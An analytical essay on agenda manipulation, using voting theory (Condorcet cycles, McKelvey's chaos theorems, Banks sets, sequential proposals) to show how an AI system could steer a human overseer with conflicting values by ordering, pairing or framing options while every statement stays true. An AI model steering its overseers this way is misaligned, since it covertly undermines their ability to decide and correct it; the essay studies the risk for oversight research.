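# Agenda manipulation of decision-makers with unresolved value conflicts

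## What it means to steer someone by arranging their choices

Agenda manipulation means influencing a decision by controlling which options come up, in what order, against which alternatives and in what words. Political scientists have studied it mainly in legislatures, where the person who schedules the votes can sometimes determine which bill passes without changing any member's mind. The political scientist William Riker coined the term "heresthetic" for it in the 1980s to distinguish it from rhetoric, which works by changing what people prefer. The same influence is possible wherever one party chooses among options that another lays out, as many people who supervise AI systems now do.

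Suppose a hospital network uses an AI system to allocate a scarce treatment, and an official has to choose the rule it will follow. Rule A gives the treatment to the patients most likely to survive with it. Rule B gives it to the sickest. Rule C draws lots among the patients who have asked for it. If the official considers only the number of lives saved, she ranks the rules A, B, C. If she gives priority to the worst off, she ranks them B, C, A, because a lottery gives the sickest some chance of treatment and rule A gives them almost none. If she considers only patient consent, she ranks them C, A, B, because many of the sickest patients are too ill to consent.

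She has no settled way of weighing these values, so she chooses whichever rule is better on two of the three.

| Comparison | Total lives saved | Priority to the worst off | Patient consent | Majority of values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | A | B | A | **A** |
| B or C | B | B | C | **B** |
| C or A | A | C | C | **C** |

A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Each of her values alone ranks the rules consistently from best to worst, and the circle appears only when she combines them. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same pattern in majority voting in the eighteenth century. One person with three values may or may not resemble a committee of three voters, but if she does decide this way, the order in which someone asks her about the rules can determine which one the hospital adopts.

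The official is the system's *overseer*, the person who approves, rejects or directs what the AI system does. A group or another AI model can also be the overseer. The *agenda* is the order and grouping in which the options reach her, and the *agenda-setter* is whoever chooses it, which might be a colleague, the designer of a form, or the AI system itself. The word "agenda" doesn't imply a hidden purpose here, so a list of questions is an agenda even if nobody wants anything from the answers.

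### Three forms of unresolved conflict

The official's conflict is *unresolved* because her values rank the options differently and she has no settled rule for weighing them. If she had decided that lives come first and that the other values only break ties, she would pick rule A however the questions were arranged, provided she stuck to that decision. A conflict can stay unresolved in more than one way, and each gives an agenda-setter a different way to influence the choice.

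The table shows a *cycle*, a pattern of pairwise verdicts in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The agenda-setter influences the outcome through the order of the comparisons, without changing the official's verdict on any pair. The official compares two rules, then compares the winner with the third, so two questions are enough to leave one rule standing. One of the three possible comparisons is therefore never made, and the agenda-setter chooses which.

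Suppose instead that she does not count her values like votes, and that she cannot say whether A or C is better. If she were indifferent between them, a small improvement to A, such as saving one more life, would make her prefer it to C. If she still cannot say after the improvement, she has a *preference gap*, meaning that she neither prefers one option nor is indifferent between them. The system can use such gaps to steer her through **pairing**, the choice of which options she compares. Say that she firmly prefers A to B but has a gap between C and each of the others. If the system shows her A and B, she picks A and never considers C. If it shows her A and C, she has no preference to act on, and her choice is likely to depend on something else, such as which rule is already in force or which is at the top of the page.

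Her verdicts may also depend on how the facts are described. A *framing effect* is a change in judgment caused only by a different description of the same facts, and using such effects to influence someone is **framing**. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) reports some evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation when they hear that 90% of patients survive it than when they hear that 10% die. The hospital's system could likewise tell the official that 80 of every 100 patients treated under rule A will live, or that 20 will die. Choosing to mention that rule A turns away the sickest would be selective emphasis, because that is a further fact about the rule. Selective emphasis is closely related to framing and often occurs with it.

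Order can also influence a decision through an *order effect*, a change in judgment caused only by the order in which someone sees cases or options. The official might think better of rule B if she reads about a dying patient before she sees the survival tables than if she reads the same two documents in reverse order. This differs from a cycle, where her judgments stay the same and the order only determines which of them decide the outcome. An overseer could be susceptible to one and not the other, so evidence about cycles does not carry over to order effects.

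### Lying, bribery and argument

Rearranging the questions can steer the official without changing what she believes about the rules, as a lie would, or what she stands to gain from her choice, as a bribe would. It also need not give her a reason she had not weighed, as a new argument would. Every statement in these examples may be true, so checking the system's statements for accuracy would not catch this kind of steering.

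Whether such rearrangement counts as manipulation depends on the theory. Philosophers usually place manipulation between rational persuasion and coercion, but they disagree about what defines it. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define it as hidden influence, which the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. On this account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as especially influential, a slanted agenda would stop being manipulative once the official understood how it worked. Moti Gorin instead defines manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. A rule's position in a list of questions is no reason to adopt it, so on Gorin's account a deliberately slanted agenda could be manipulative even if the official saw the slant. The hidden-influence account has trouble explaining nagging and guilt trips, which most people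 call manipulative even though they are done openly. Still, it covers the case that matters most for oversight, which is the hidden slant, because an official who sees a slant can ask for a different agenda.

OpenAI also separates steering from lying. Its Model Spec (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, has one rule against lying and another headed "Don't have an agenda", meaning a hidden purpose. The second rule forbids a model to steer the user, directly or indirectly, towards ends of its own, and its examples include "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints". The two rules overlap, because the rule on lying also covers deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding and, unless the model has explicit instructions to the contrary, covertly pursuing goals in ways that materially influence its content. As the rules are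 worded, a model that gave a complete and accurate list would break both if it had arranged the list to serve an undisclosed goal of its own. Without such a goal, it would break neither, even though the order of the list could still influence the official.

### Why someone always sets the agenda

A physician has to describe an operation by its survival rate or its fatality rate, and one who gives both still has to say one first. Similarly, the hospital's system has to start its questions with one of its three rules, and that starting point may affect the official even if nobody planned it.

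Defenders of "nudges", small changes to the setting of a choice that predictably shift what people do while leaving all their options open, have long argued that if influence is unavoidable, nobody can object to doing it deliberately and well. In reply, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man on a crowded subway car. He cannot avoid bumping into people, but that does not entitle him to bump a rival for a job out through the closing doors.

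In *The inevitability argument for choice architecture and the evidence-based view*, Ivanković and Moles (2025) argue that nobody has to nudge or arrange choices for the chooser's own good. Settings will influence people regardless, but this is trivially true. They use two cafeteria managers to show when control over that influence is also inevitable. Carolyn can predict what customers will buy under every possible layout, including the one she found when she arrived. Bill knows the effect of only one layout. If he uses it, a customer who resents being steered has a fair complaint, because Bill could have left things alone. If Carolyn leaves the counters as they are, she still does so knowing what people will buy as a result. Both managers control the cafeteria, but only Carolyn inevitably controls the effects on customers, and Ivanković and Moles conclude that it makes little moral difference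 whether she rearranges the food or leaves it.

Their argument does not excuse the man on the subway, because it is neutral about which effects a person in Carolyn's position should aim for, but it does rule out the excuse of having done nothing. If the hospital's system can predict which rule the official will adopt under each order of questions, then by the same reasoning it controls the result even if it keeps to the order on an old form. A weaker system would also influence her, but it could not predict the direction. A system's control over an overseer can therefore grow with its predictive ability while its aims stay the same.

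### Why the question arises for supervised AI

An AI system often writes the list of options that its human overseer chooses from, though people tend to picture oversight as a human checking what the system proposes. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined why Claude Code, the company's coding agent, stops work on its own. In a sample of half a million completed turns, classified by Anthropic's own model Claude, the most common reason was to offer the user a choice between proposed approaches, at 35% of stops. Requests for approval or confirmation made up 11%. These figures come from software work in late 2025 and early 2026, where few choices involve a conflict between saving lives and respecting consent. They show that the agent often drafts the options, but not that those options favor a particular choice.

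For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at the researchers' own company. One of the four kinds of oversight the developers performed was planning the work with the agent, so the agent helped shape the options before there was anything to inspect. The developers also took shortcuts, such as treating passed tests as a guarantee that code was correct. The hospital official has no such test for her choice of rule, so if she took a shortcut, it would more likely be relying on the system's summary.

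Such summaries can become slanted unintentionally. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that developers build agents to show their workings "on their own terms" rather than on the overseer's. They describe a possible feedback loop that begins when a tired overseer approves plans that read smoothly. If developers train on those approvals as signs of success, the system shifts towards confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim, which make careful review less likely next time. They present the loop as a risk and do not measure it, but each step requires only ordinary training practice.

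The loop is one case of a system having an incentive to influence people, whether or not it has anything worth calling an intention. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) treats incentives and intent as separate dimensions of manipulation, alongside covertness and harm. A system's rewards usually depend in some way on what people do, so a system that can influence people with little effort will often have an incentive to do so.

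### What would count as evidence

An unresolved conflict makes steering hard to detect even in principle. If the official had a settled ranking, an observer could check whether an agenda had led her away from it. Without one, no rule is plainly the wrong result, because whichever she adopts, another ranks higher on two of her three values. An observer can still test whether her choice depends on the agenda by keeping the official and the facts the same, changing only the order, pairing or wording of the options, and seeing whether she adopts a different rule.

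Proofs can establish how far an agenda-setter could get against an overseer who decides in a given way, and how much the agenda-setter would have to know about her, but experiments are needed to show that real overseers decide that way. Those experiments would have to show that people facing moral conflicts give cyclic verdicts, leave gaps or change their minds with the wording often enough that a system would meet such cases in ordinary work. The most direct support for the worry would be a trial in which an AI system chose the arrangement, kept every statement true, and moved decisions towards a target set by the researchers more often than a random arrangement did. The random arrangement is the right baseline because every agenda has some influence.

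The worry would weaken if overseers anticipated where a series of questions was leading, or asked for the comparison that the system had left out. It would also weaken if cycles were rare, or if order and wording had less effect on people who knew the subject or had time to think. Someone who changes their verdict after a rewording may be responding sensibly to information. For example, a patient who hears a doctor speak of survival rather than death may reasonably take this as a hint that the doctor recommends the operation. An experiment has to rule out this explanation before its results count as evidence of steering.

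## Theorems on what control of the voting order can achieve

Suppose the hospital official, for whom A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, at each question chooses the rule she ranks higher of the two in front of her, without looking ahead. Political scientists call this *sincere choice*.

To get her to adopt rule A, the system first asks her to choose between B and C. She picks B, and then picks A over B. To get her to adopt B, the system starts with C and A. She picks C, and then picks B over C. To get her to adopt C, it starts with A and B. She picks A, and then picks C over A.

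The rule introduced last always wins. Each rule loses to only one of the others, so the system saves its preferred rule for last and has the official compare the other two first. In that comparison, she eliminates the only rule that could have beaten the preferred one.

She could at least defend any of these results, because each rule comes first on one of her values. That changes when the system adds a fourth option. Rule D gives the treatment to the sickest, as B does, but its paperwork is slower, so a few doses expire and staff skip some of the consent interviews. D is slightly worse than B on every value and otherwise ranks where B does, which means that it loses to A and beats C. The system now asks three questions:

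1. A or B? She picks A, on lives and consent.
2. A or C? She picks C, on priority to the worst off and consent.
3. C or D? She picks D, on lives and priority to the worst off.

The hospital adopts D, although all three of her values rank B above it. She never compared B with D, and she answered honestly every time. Unlike A, B or C, D is plainly the wrong result, because no way of weighing the three values would put it above B. Economists say B *Pareto-dominates* D.

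### Adding options without limit

An agenda-setter who can invent options freely can do far more than this. McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, treated options as points in a space of two or more dimensions. For the hospital, the dimensions might be the weight a rule gives to severity and the time it allows patients to decide. Each voter has an ideal point and prefers options closer to it. Here, the official's values take the place of the voters.

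The theorem also requires that there be no *Condorcet winner*, an option that beats every other in pairwise comparison. Voters must choose sincerely, and the agenda-setter must know everyone's preferences and be free to add points and put them in any order. Under these conditions, some sequence of majority votes leads from any point in the space to any other.

Reflecting the current rule across the line through two of the three ideal points gives a point exactly as far from those two ideals as the current rule is. A rule just short of that point is slightly closer to both, so it beats the current rule on two of the three values, however far it is from the third ideal. The table shows five successive moves of this kind, starting from the center of an equilateral triangle of ideal points, 2 units from each.

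| Moves made | Distance from the ideal for lives | Distance from the ideal for the worst off | Distance from the ideal for consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 5.3 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 7.2 | 5.3 |
| 4 | 8.7 | 7.2 | 5.3 |
| 5 | 8.7 | 7.2 | 10.6 |

Each move makes the rule much worse on one value and better on the other two by amounts too small to show in the table. The official accepts each move because she counts how many values it improves and ignores the size of the gains and losses. After three moves, the rule is worse on every value than the one she started with.

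Getting from there to a chosen target is easier. *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) gives a bound that, for this triangle, means a point beats any other point more than 2 units further from the center. After five moves the rule is about 8.7 units out, so one more question can bring it to any point within about 6.7 units of the center. For a more distant target, the system makes more outward moves first.

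McKelvey's first proof relied on preferences based on distance. In *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979), he needed only continuous preferences, no two of which coincide locally, and concluded that agendas can generally reach virtually any point, including Pareto-dominated ones. Norman Schofield had published a version in 1978 for preferences smooth enough to be described with calculus. He also gave conditions under which a policy could move along a continuous path through tiny amendments. Jeffrey Banks later corrected errors in some of those proofs.

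These results, often called "chaos theorems", prove only that a path exists. The name suggests a forecast, but the theorems give no probability that an agenda-setter would find the path, or that a haphazard series of questions would lead to an extreme. The claim that a Condorcet winner is "almost always" absent refers to the possible arrangements of points in a continuous space. In two dimensions, a point can be unbeaten only if every *median line* (a line with no more than half of the ideal points on either side) passes through it, and a slight shift in one ideal point usually breaks this condition. The claim doesn't estimate how often a real choice among three or four rules contains a cycle.

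Feld and colleagues also calculated a limit on outward movement using the *yolk*, the smallest circle that touches every median line. If the yolk has radius r, then k questions can move the outcome at most 2kr further from the yolk's center. The moves must also swing back and forth more and more widely. In the triangle, where r is 1, the five moves are about 2, 4, 8, 10 and 14 units long.

An overseer who refused large changes would therefore block most of the route. In an example with r = 1 and a cap of 6 units per move, Feld and colleagues found that the cap has no effect 2 units from the center. It cuts the possible outward gain to less than a third at 10 units and to a tenth at 30. They expect the yolk to be small in most large groups, which would keep outcomes near the center even without a cap. A person with three conflicting values has less of this protection, because the yolk's radius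 in the triangle is half the distance from the center to each ideal.

### Looking ahead

Now suppose the official sees the whole agenda before she answers. She makes a *farsighted choice* if she chooses at each step according to the final outcome each option would lead to.

Under sincere choice, asking her to choose between B and C, and then between the winner and A, gave A. If she looks ahead, she sees that B would lose to A and C would beat it, so her first choice is between ending with A and ending with C. She prefers C, so she picks C. The system can still get A, but it has to ask about A and C first and then bring in B. Picking A then leads to A, because A beats B, and picking C leads to B, because B beats C. She prefers A to B, so she picks A.

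| Agenda | Result of sincere choice | Result of farsighted choice |
|---|---|---|
| B or C, then A | A | C |
| A or C, then B | B | A |
| A or B, then C | C | B |

The system can still obtain any of the three rules if she looks ahead, but it has to know whether she does. If she chooses sincerely, it puts its favorite last, and if she looks ahead, it puts last the rule that its favorite beats. Miller, Grofman and Feld, in *Cycle avoiding trajectories*, describe the two methods as mirror images, one embodying memory and the other foresight. Political scientists have used laboratory committees to test which one people use.

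Rule D, by contrast, no longer wins under the agenda that produced it, which was A or B, then C, then D. The official can see that picking C at the second question would leave her with D. Whichever of A and B has survived to that point, she is really choosing between it and D, and she keeps it. At the first question she is therefore choosing between A and B, and she ends with A.

No reordering of the four rules helps the system, because D cannot win under any order. *Sophisticated voting outcomes and agenda control* (Banks, 1985) uses a short procedure for finding the farsighted result. The procedure starts with the option that enters last and works backward, keeping an option only if it beats every option kept so far. The last option kept wins. D beats only C, so it can be kept only if neither A nor B has been kept already. If the procedure reaches B after keeping D, B beats both C and D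 and replaces D as the last option kept, unless A already has. If it reaches B before D, it keeps B unless it has already kept A, and D is then rejected because both A and B beat it.

### Which outcomes survive foresight

Political scientists use three sets of options, each at least as large as the next, to describe what an agenda-setter can obtain. The *top cycle* is the smallest set of options whose members all beat every option outside it. Each member can reach any other option through a chain of wins, however long. D beats C, C beats A and A beats B, so D reaches all the others, and all four rules are in the top cycle. Under sincere choice, an agenda-setter who can choose which options to include can make any member win by presenting the options in the reverse order of such a chain.

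The *uncovered set* is stricter, containing only the options that no other option covers. One option covers another if it beats that option and everything that option beats. B covers D because B beats both D and C, the only rule that D beats. An uncovered option can reach every other option in one or two wins, whereas D needs three to reach B. A Pareto-dominated option is always covered, because the option that dominates it also beats everything it beats.

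Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast proved in 1984 that farsighted voters who know the full list beforehand will never end with an option that the starting option covers. They had concluded in a 1981 working paper, *Uncovered Sets and Sophisticated Voting Outcomes with Implications for Agenda Institutions*, that the way an institution builds its agendas constrains what majorities can choose. If the hospital already uses B, the system cannot move a farsighted official to D with a fixed list of pairwise questions.

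Some uncovered options can never win either, as Banks showed with an example of nine options. The options that can win are exactly the members of the *Banks set*. An option is a member if it tops a chain in which each option beats all those below it and no option outside the chain beats every option in it. A tops the chain A, B, D; B tops the chain B, D, C; and C tops the chain C, A. D beats only C, and B beats both of them, so D is not a member. With three voters the Banks set and the uncovered set are always the same, so the refinement makes no difference for the official.

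Banks also proved that an agenda-setter can obtain at least three different outcomes from farsighted voters whenever there is no Condorcet winner. With foresight, the official avoids D under this procedure, but whoever writes the list still chooses among A, B and C. The outcome still depends on the agenda when the participants help shape it. Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton treated the agenda as the product of strategic behavior and found that the possible outcomes under this procedure again make up the Banks set.

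### Other ways of asking

The results so far all assume an *amendment procedure*, in which voters choose between two options and then between the winner and the next option, until none remain. *Complexities of Majority Voting* (Miller, 2015) associates this procedure with English-speaking legislatures. Parliaments in continental Europe more often use a *successive procedure*, in which members vote on whether to accept one option at a time and stop at the first one they accept.

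Suppose the system asks the official about D, then C, then A, and she gets B if she refuses all three. Looking ahead, she sees that she would choose A over B at the last question and C over A at the second, so refusing D would leave her with C. She prefers D to C, so she accepts D at the first question. She reasoned correctly, and B was on the list throughout. A request to approve a single plan has the same structure if refusing it brings up another plan and she cannot return to the one she refused.

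Miller (1977), in *Graph-Theoretical Approaches to the Theory of Voting*, showed that the successive procedure lets an agenda-setter obtain any member of the top cycle from farsighted voters. Barberà and Gerber (2017), in *Sequential voting and agenda manipulation*, compared the successive and amendment procedures when the number of votes a proposal needs is not a bare majority. Whatever the required number, the successive procedure allows at least as many outcomes as the amendment procedure, and sometimes more. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* noted that agendas in Congress often do not follow the amendment pattern. It found that allowing every type of agenda permitted by common parliamentary practice increases the agenda-setter's influence, even over strategic voters.

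A system that converses with its overseer need not commit to a list of questions in advance. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) studies an agenda-setter who makes each proposal after seeing the result of the last vote. The paper's opening example has the same pattern of verdicts as the hospital's four rules. Suppose the hospital starts with B, and the system prefers D, then C, then A, then B. With a fixed list of pairwise questions, the best outcome the system can get from a farsighted official is C. If it can choose its proposals as it goes, three rounds are enough to get D.

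The argument works backward from the last round, in which the system proposes the rule it likes best among those that beat the standing rule. It proposes A if B is standing, C if A is standing, and D if C is standing. By the same reasoning, with two rounds left, the final rule will be C if B is standing and D if A is standing.

In the first round the system proposes A. The official sees that accepting A will end in D and refusing it will end in C. She prefers D to C, so she accepts. She then accepts C, and finally D, for the same reason. Although she foresaw each step, she has moved from B to D, which is worse on every value.

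The result depends on her being unable to commit to later choices. If she could commit at the outset to refusing every proposal, she would keep B. In a committee, no member can make that commitment for the others. Ali and colleagues assume that neither the voters nor the agenda-setter can commit to future choices.

What the system can achieve also depends on whether there is a known deadline. Without one, discussion ends only when the official refuses a proposal or the system proposes the rule already standing. Starting from B, the system can then get only A. Once A is standing, the official refuses C, because she knows C would lead to D and she prefers A to D. Ali and colleagues conclude that an agenda-setter may gain from inventing a deadline where none exists.

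Their main theorem applies to any finite number of options, provided no one's ranking has ties. They call a problem *manipulable* if, for every option except the agenda-setter's favorite, there is another option that both the agenda-setter and a majority prefer. An agenda-setter with enough rounds gets its favorite from every starting point if and only if the problem is manipulable. If it is, one round fewer than the number of options is always enough.

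The condition can fail. If D were slightly worse and saved fewer lives than C, C would beat D. The system would then have nothing to offer in place of C that it preferred, and a farsighted official would never go beyond C.

When options lie in a continuous space and preferences depend on distance, the condition almost always holds in three or more dimensions. In two dimensions, it fails whenever the agenda-setter's ideal lies outside the region that the voters' ideals span. An agenda-setter may therefore gain by attaching an extra issue to a decision, even an issue on which it already has what it wants. This also makes the limits that Feld and colleagues found somewhat less reassuring. Their caps on outward movement apply to particular kinds of agenda. An agenda-setter that makes proposals one by one can reach an extreme ideal even when the voters mostly agree, provided the voters look ahead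 and know when the last round will be.

### Where control runs out

The voting order does not affect the outcome when the options fall along a single line and every ranking is *single-peaked*, meaning that it declines steadily in both directions from a favorite. The median favorite is then a Condorcet winner. The rankings might be single-peaked if the hospital's rules differed only in how much weight they gave to severity. They cannot all be single-peaked for A, B and C, because a single-peaked ranking never puts the middle option last. Each of these rules comes last on one of the official's values, so none of them can be in the middle.

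A Condorcet winner strongly protects against agenda manipulation. Barberà and Gerber proved that when one exists, farsighted voters choose it under every ordering, by either procedure, and that when none exists, some reordering changes the result. Their proof assumes that voters know one another's preferences. According to *Agendas, Strategic Voting, and Signaling with Incomplete Information*, a Condorcet winner can lose when voters lack this knowledge, even if nearly everyone on the committee likes it best. An overseer who cannot predict her own later verdicts may be in a similar position to these voters.

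The winning option also has to reach the agenda. In *A Shut Mouth Catches No Flies* (2017), Barberà and Gerber studied committees that first decide which issues to vote on, and found that under two prominent voting procedures, strategic behavior can keep essentially any set of issues off the agenda. The official's foresight can protect her from a bad ordering of A, B, C and D only if someone has told her about all four.

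Requiring more than a majority does not reliably prevent manipulation. Barberà and Gerber found that a simple majority leaves the fewest situations open to manipulation, but that where manipulation is possible, no threshold is always best at limiting it. If the official replaced a standing rule only when all three values favored the change, whichever of A, B and C was standing at the start would remain, because her values never agree about them. The person setting the order would then control the outcome by choosing the starting rule.

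Restrictions on the agenda can give more protection. Legislatures in the English-speaking world normally vote on the status quo last, so any new option must beat it directly. If the hospital already uses B, only A can replace it, whether or not the official looks ahead. But this protection depends on the starting rule, because if the hospital uses C, the system can offer D as the only alternative, and she will take it. In *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models*, Shepsle (1979) considered voting on one dimension at a time. When rankings on each dimension are single-peaked and do not depend on the others, the median wins on every dimension, regardless of the order of the votes. Bundling issues, the tactic that helps the agenda-setter in the model of Ali and colleagues, removes this restriction.

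The agenda-setter must also find the right agenda. *On the Complexity of the Two-Stage Majoritarian Rule* (2023) notes that researchers long left open how much computation this takes, although they had studied the question for knockout tournaments. Under sincere choice, this means finding a chain of wins from the starting option to the target, which a computer can do quickly for thousands of options, given every verdict. Foresight makes the calculation harder, and Banks knew of no simple method for computing the full set of farsighted outcomes.

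The more serious obstacle is predicting the official's verdicts. McKelvey's agenda-setter knows everyone's preferences, and one wrong guess can make the agenda fail. If the official unexpectedly preferred A to C, the agenda meant to produce D would stop at A. The official would also have to notice and act on the tiny differences that the geometric proof relies on. If she kept the current rule unless a new one was clearly better, the five moves across the triangle would fail at the first step.

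*Monopoly agenda control with privately informed voters* (2024) models an agenda-setter who lacks information that the voters hold but can learn from their votes. When they reject a proposal, the status quo stays in place for that period, and the agenda-setter studies the record of who voted which way before proposing again. An AI system that has handled an overseer's earlier decisions already has such a record, and when she explains a refusal, it learns more than it would from a vote alone.

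## Whether one divided person can be treated as a committee

The voting theorems are about groups, so they apply to the hospital official only if her values can take the place of voters. One reason to doubt this is that committee members are separate people who may never agree on how much each of them has at stake, whereas the official can think about all three of her values together.

In *Is Individual Choice Less Problematic than Collective Choice?*, Kavka (1991) described a common view that the theory of individual choice is much less problematic than that of collective choice. He noted that philosophers and economists often assume a person's choices accurately reflect her underlying preferences or values. If that were true of the official, her choice of a rule would reveal a ranking she already had, and she would have no conflict that someone could exploit by setting the agenda.

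### Values in place of voters

Kenneth May questioned this view in 1954. Experimenters had found that people who compared options two at a time often gave cyclic answers, and May suggested that they preferred whichever option was better on more criteria, which is also how the official decides. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem*, May linked such cycles to a result that the economist Kenneth Arrow had published in 1951. Arrow proved that no method for turning several people's rankings of three or more options into a single ranking can meet all five of the conditions below.

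| Condition | For a committee | For the official |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering | The committee's verdicts rank all the options, without cycles | Her overall verdicts rank all the rules, without cycles |
| Unrestricted domain | The method works whatever rankings the members hold | The method works however her values rank the rules |
| Pareto | If every member prefers X to Y, so does the committee | If X is better than Y on every value, she prefers X |
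| Independence | The verdict on X and Y depends only on how members rank those two | The verdict on X and Y depends only on how her values rank those two |
| No dictator | No one member's preferences always prevail | No one value always prevails |

Counting values meets every condition except the first, which it fails because of the cycle.

Not all of Arrow's conditions are as reasonable for one person as for a committee. Committee members can complain if one of them always gets their way, but a person doesn't owe each of her values a say. If the official decided on the basis of lives and used her other values only to break ties, lives would be a "dictator" in Arrow's sense, but she would not be wronging the value of consent. One person can therefore avoid the theorem's conclusion in a way that a committee usually cannot.

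The philosopher Susan Hurley objected to the unrestricted domain. A voting method has to cope with every combination of rankings because a voter might rank the same options differently tomorrow, but a moral value's ranking of them is fixed. Priority to the worst off always ranks rule B above rule A, so the official doesn't need a method that could handle the reverse.

Hurley's objection weakens the case for applying Arrow's theorem to one person, but it doesn't affect the official's cycle, which depends only on the rankings she actually has. Other versions of the theorem also apply to a single set of rankings. They replace independence with a requirement that she treat two comparisons alike whenever her values divide over them in the same way. If she picks one rule over another because lives and consent favor it, against the interests of the worst off, she must side with lives and consent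 whenever her values divide that way. She has good reason to reject this requirement, since it applies whether a thousand lives are at stake or one.

Levi (1982), in *Conflict and Social Agency*, defended the comparison between people and groups without relying on votes. The economist James Buchanan had argued that if only individuals have values, it makes no sense to ask whether a group chooses rationally. Levi replied that the same standards apply to anything with beliefs, goals and choices, including a committee or an automaton. He also pointed out that Arrow's formalism fits a single person trying to promote the welfare of others, which fairly describes the official's job.

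Arrow required a group to resolve its conflicts of value before choosing, and most decision theorists have asked the same of individuals. Levi rejected the requirement for both groups and individuals. He discussed Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a son torn between staying with his mother and joining the Free French. Sartre thought the son's decision resolved the conflict. Levi thought the son can join the Free French without believing that this is best, all things considered, and that his values may conflict as much afterwards as before.

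A puzzle from the economist Maurice Allais shows how someone could choose sensibly without a ranking. An urn holds 1 red ball, 89 white and 10 blue. In the first problem, a person chooses between a million dollars for certain and a gamble that pays nothing on red, a million on white and five million on blue. In the second, the person chooses between a gamble that pays a million on red or blue and one that pays five million on blue alone. Allais reported that prudent people most often take the sure million in the first problem and the five-million gamble in the second.

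Those choices seem inconsistent with maximizing expected utility. In both problems, the million-dollar option is better if going from nothing to one million is worth more than ten times as much as going from one million to five, and worse if it is worth less. Levi supposed that the person cannot say whether the ratio is above or below ten. Expected utility then gives no answer, so the person compares the worst outcomes and chooses the sure million in the first problem. In the second problem, the worst outcomes are the same, so the person compares the next worst and chooses the five-million ticket.

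An official whose values don't settle a choice must also decide it some other way. If she relies on the layout of the page, whoever designs the page controls how she breaks the tie.

May's divided person has a firm verdict on every pair of options, and the verdicts form a cycle, whereas Levi's divided person suspends judgment on some pairs. The voting theorems require a verdict on every pair, so they apply directly only to May's person.

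### Weighing instead of counting

Counting values ignores how much each one matters, which a person can usually take into account. The economist Amartya Sen extended Arrow's framework by replacing each voter's ranking with numbers that measure strength of preference. He found that these numbers avoid Arrow's impossibility result only if they can be compared between people. Comparisons between people are contentious, but the official makes a similar comparison among her own values whenever she decides that saving many lives is worth a small loss of consent.

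Suppose she scores the rules on each value, giving 10 to the best one. Rule D resembles B but is slightly worse in every respect.

| Rule | Lives | Worst off | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 6 |
| B | 7 | 10 | 5 |
| C | 4 | 5 | 10 |
| D | 6 | 9 | 4 |

These scores still produce the cycle if she only counts how many values favor each option, but the cycle disappears if she multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results.

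| Weights (lives, worst off, consent) | A | B | C | D | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 20%, 20% | 7.4 | 7.2 | 5.4 | 6.2 | **A** |
| 20%, 60%, 20% | 3.8 | 8.4 | 5.8 | 7.4 | **B** |
| 20%, 20%, 60% | 5.8 | 6.4 | 7.8 | 5.4 | **C** |

Each set of weights gives every rule a single total, and a ranking by totals cannot be circular. With 60% on lives, C beats A by four points on each of the other two values. But A leads by six points on lives, which count three times as much as either of the others, so she prefers A. She will end with A whatever order the system asks its questions in. D finishes one point below B under any weights that add up to 100%. She would also refuse the first outward move in McKelvey's triangle, which makes one value much worse for tiny gains on the other two.

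This would settle the matter if she knew which weights to use. The scores don't determine the weights, because nothing fixes how many points of consent are worth one point of lives. Doubling all the consent scores would have the same effect as doubling the weight on consent. Levi thought it absurd to insist that someone with no grounds for a particular exchange rate must pick one to count as rational.

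This reply risks being true by definition, since a conflict counts as unresolved only if the person has no settled rule for weighing her values. It has force only if some people still lack such a rule after thinking about the question, and many may not have thought about it yet. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) treats a preference as a disposition to rank two options if one were to compare them. An official who has never compared A with C may therefore have no preference gap between them, just as a calculator can work out a sum it has not stored. If an afternoon's thought would give her the weights, the objection succeeds against her once she has done that thinking.

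The small-improvement test for a gap can help tell the difference. With the scores above, A beats C if lives get more than 40% of the weight, however she divides the rest. If she had settled on exactly 40%, the two rules would tie, and saving one more life under A would break the tie. If she can say only that lives deserve between 30% and 50%, A's total ranges from one point below C's to one point above it. To put A ahead at every weight in that range, its score for lives would have to rise by more than three points, which is more than its present lead over B and far more than one extra life would add.

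She might also avoid the cycle without any weights by grading each rule on each value and choosing the rule with the highest median grade. In the table of scores, the medians are 6 for A, 7 for B, 5 for C and 6 for D, so she would choose B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this method, median grading, as a way around Arrow's theorem that does not require measuring the strength of anyone's preferences. It does require a common standard, so that "acceptable" on consent means as much as "acceptable" on lives. If the standards differ too widely, a similar impossibility result applies. An official's conflict is therefore truly unresolved only if she lacks both a common set of grades and a set of weights.

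Such people may exist, but lacking weights does not by itself give them cyclic preferences. *A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference* (2019) uses a standard model that represents a person with gaps by a set of utility functions. She ranks one option at least as high as another only when every function in the set does. If every function puts X above Y and Y above Z, every function also puts X above Z, so no cycle can arise. If the official takes all three sets of weights in the table seriously, she prefers B to D and has a gap between every other pair.

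*A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference* notes that someone with consistent but incomplete preferences may still choose in a cycle when forced to decide. If the official has no preference between two options and settles each such pair by counting how many of her values favor each one, she will pick A over B, B over C and C over A without acting against a preference. The voting theorems would then describe her forced choices but not her preferences.

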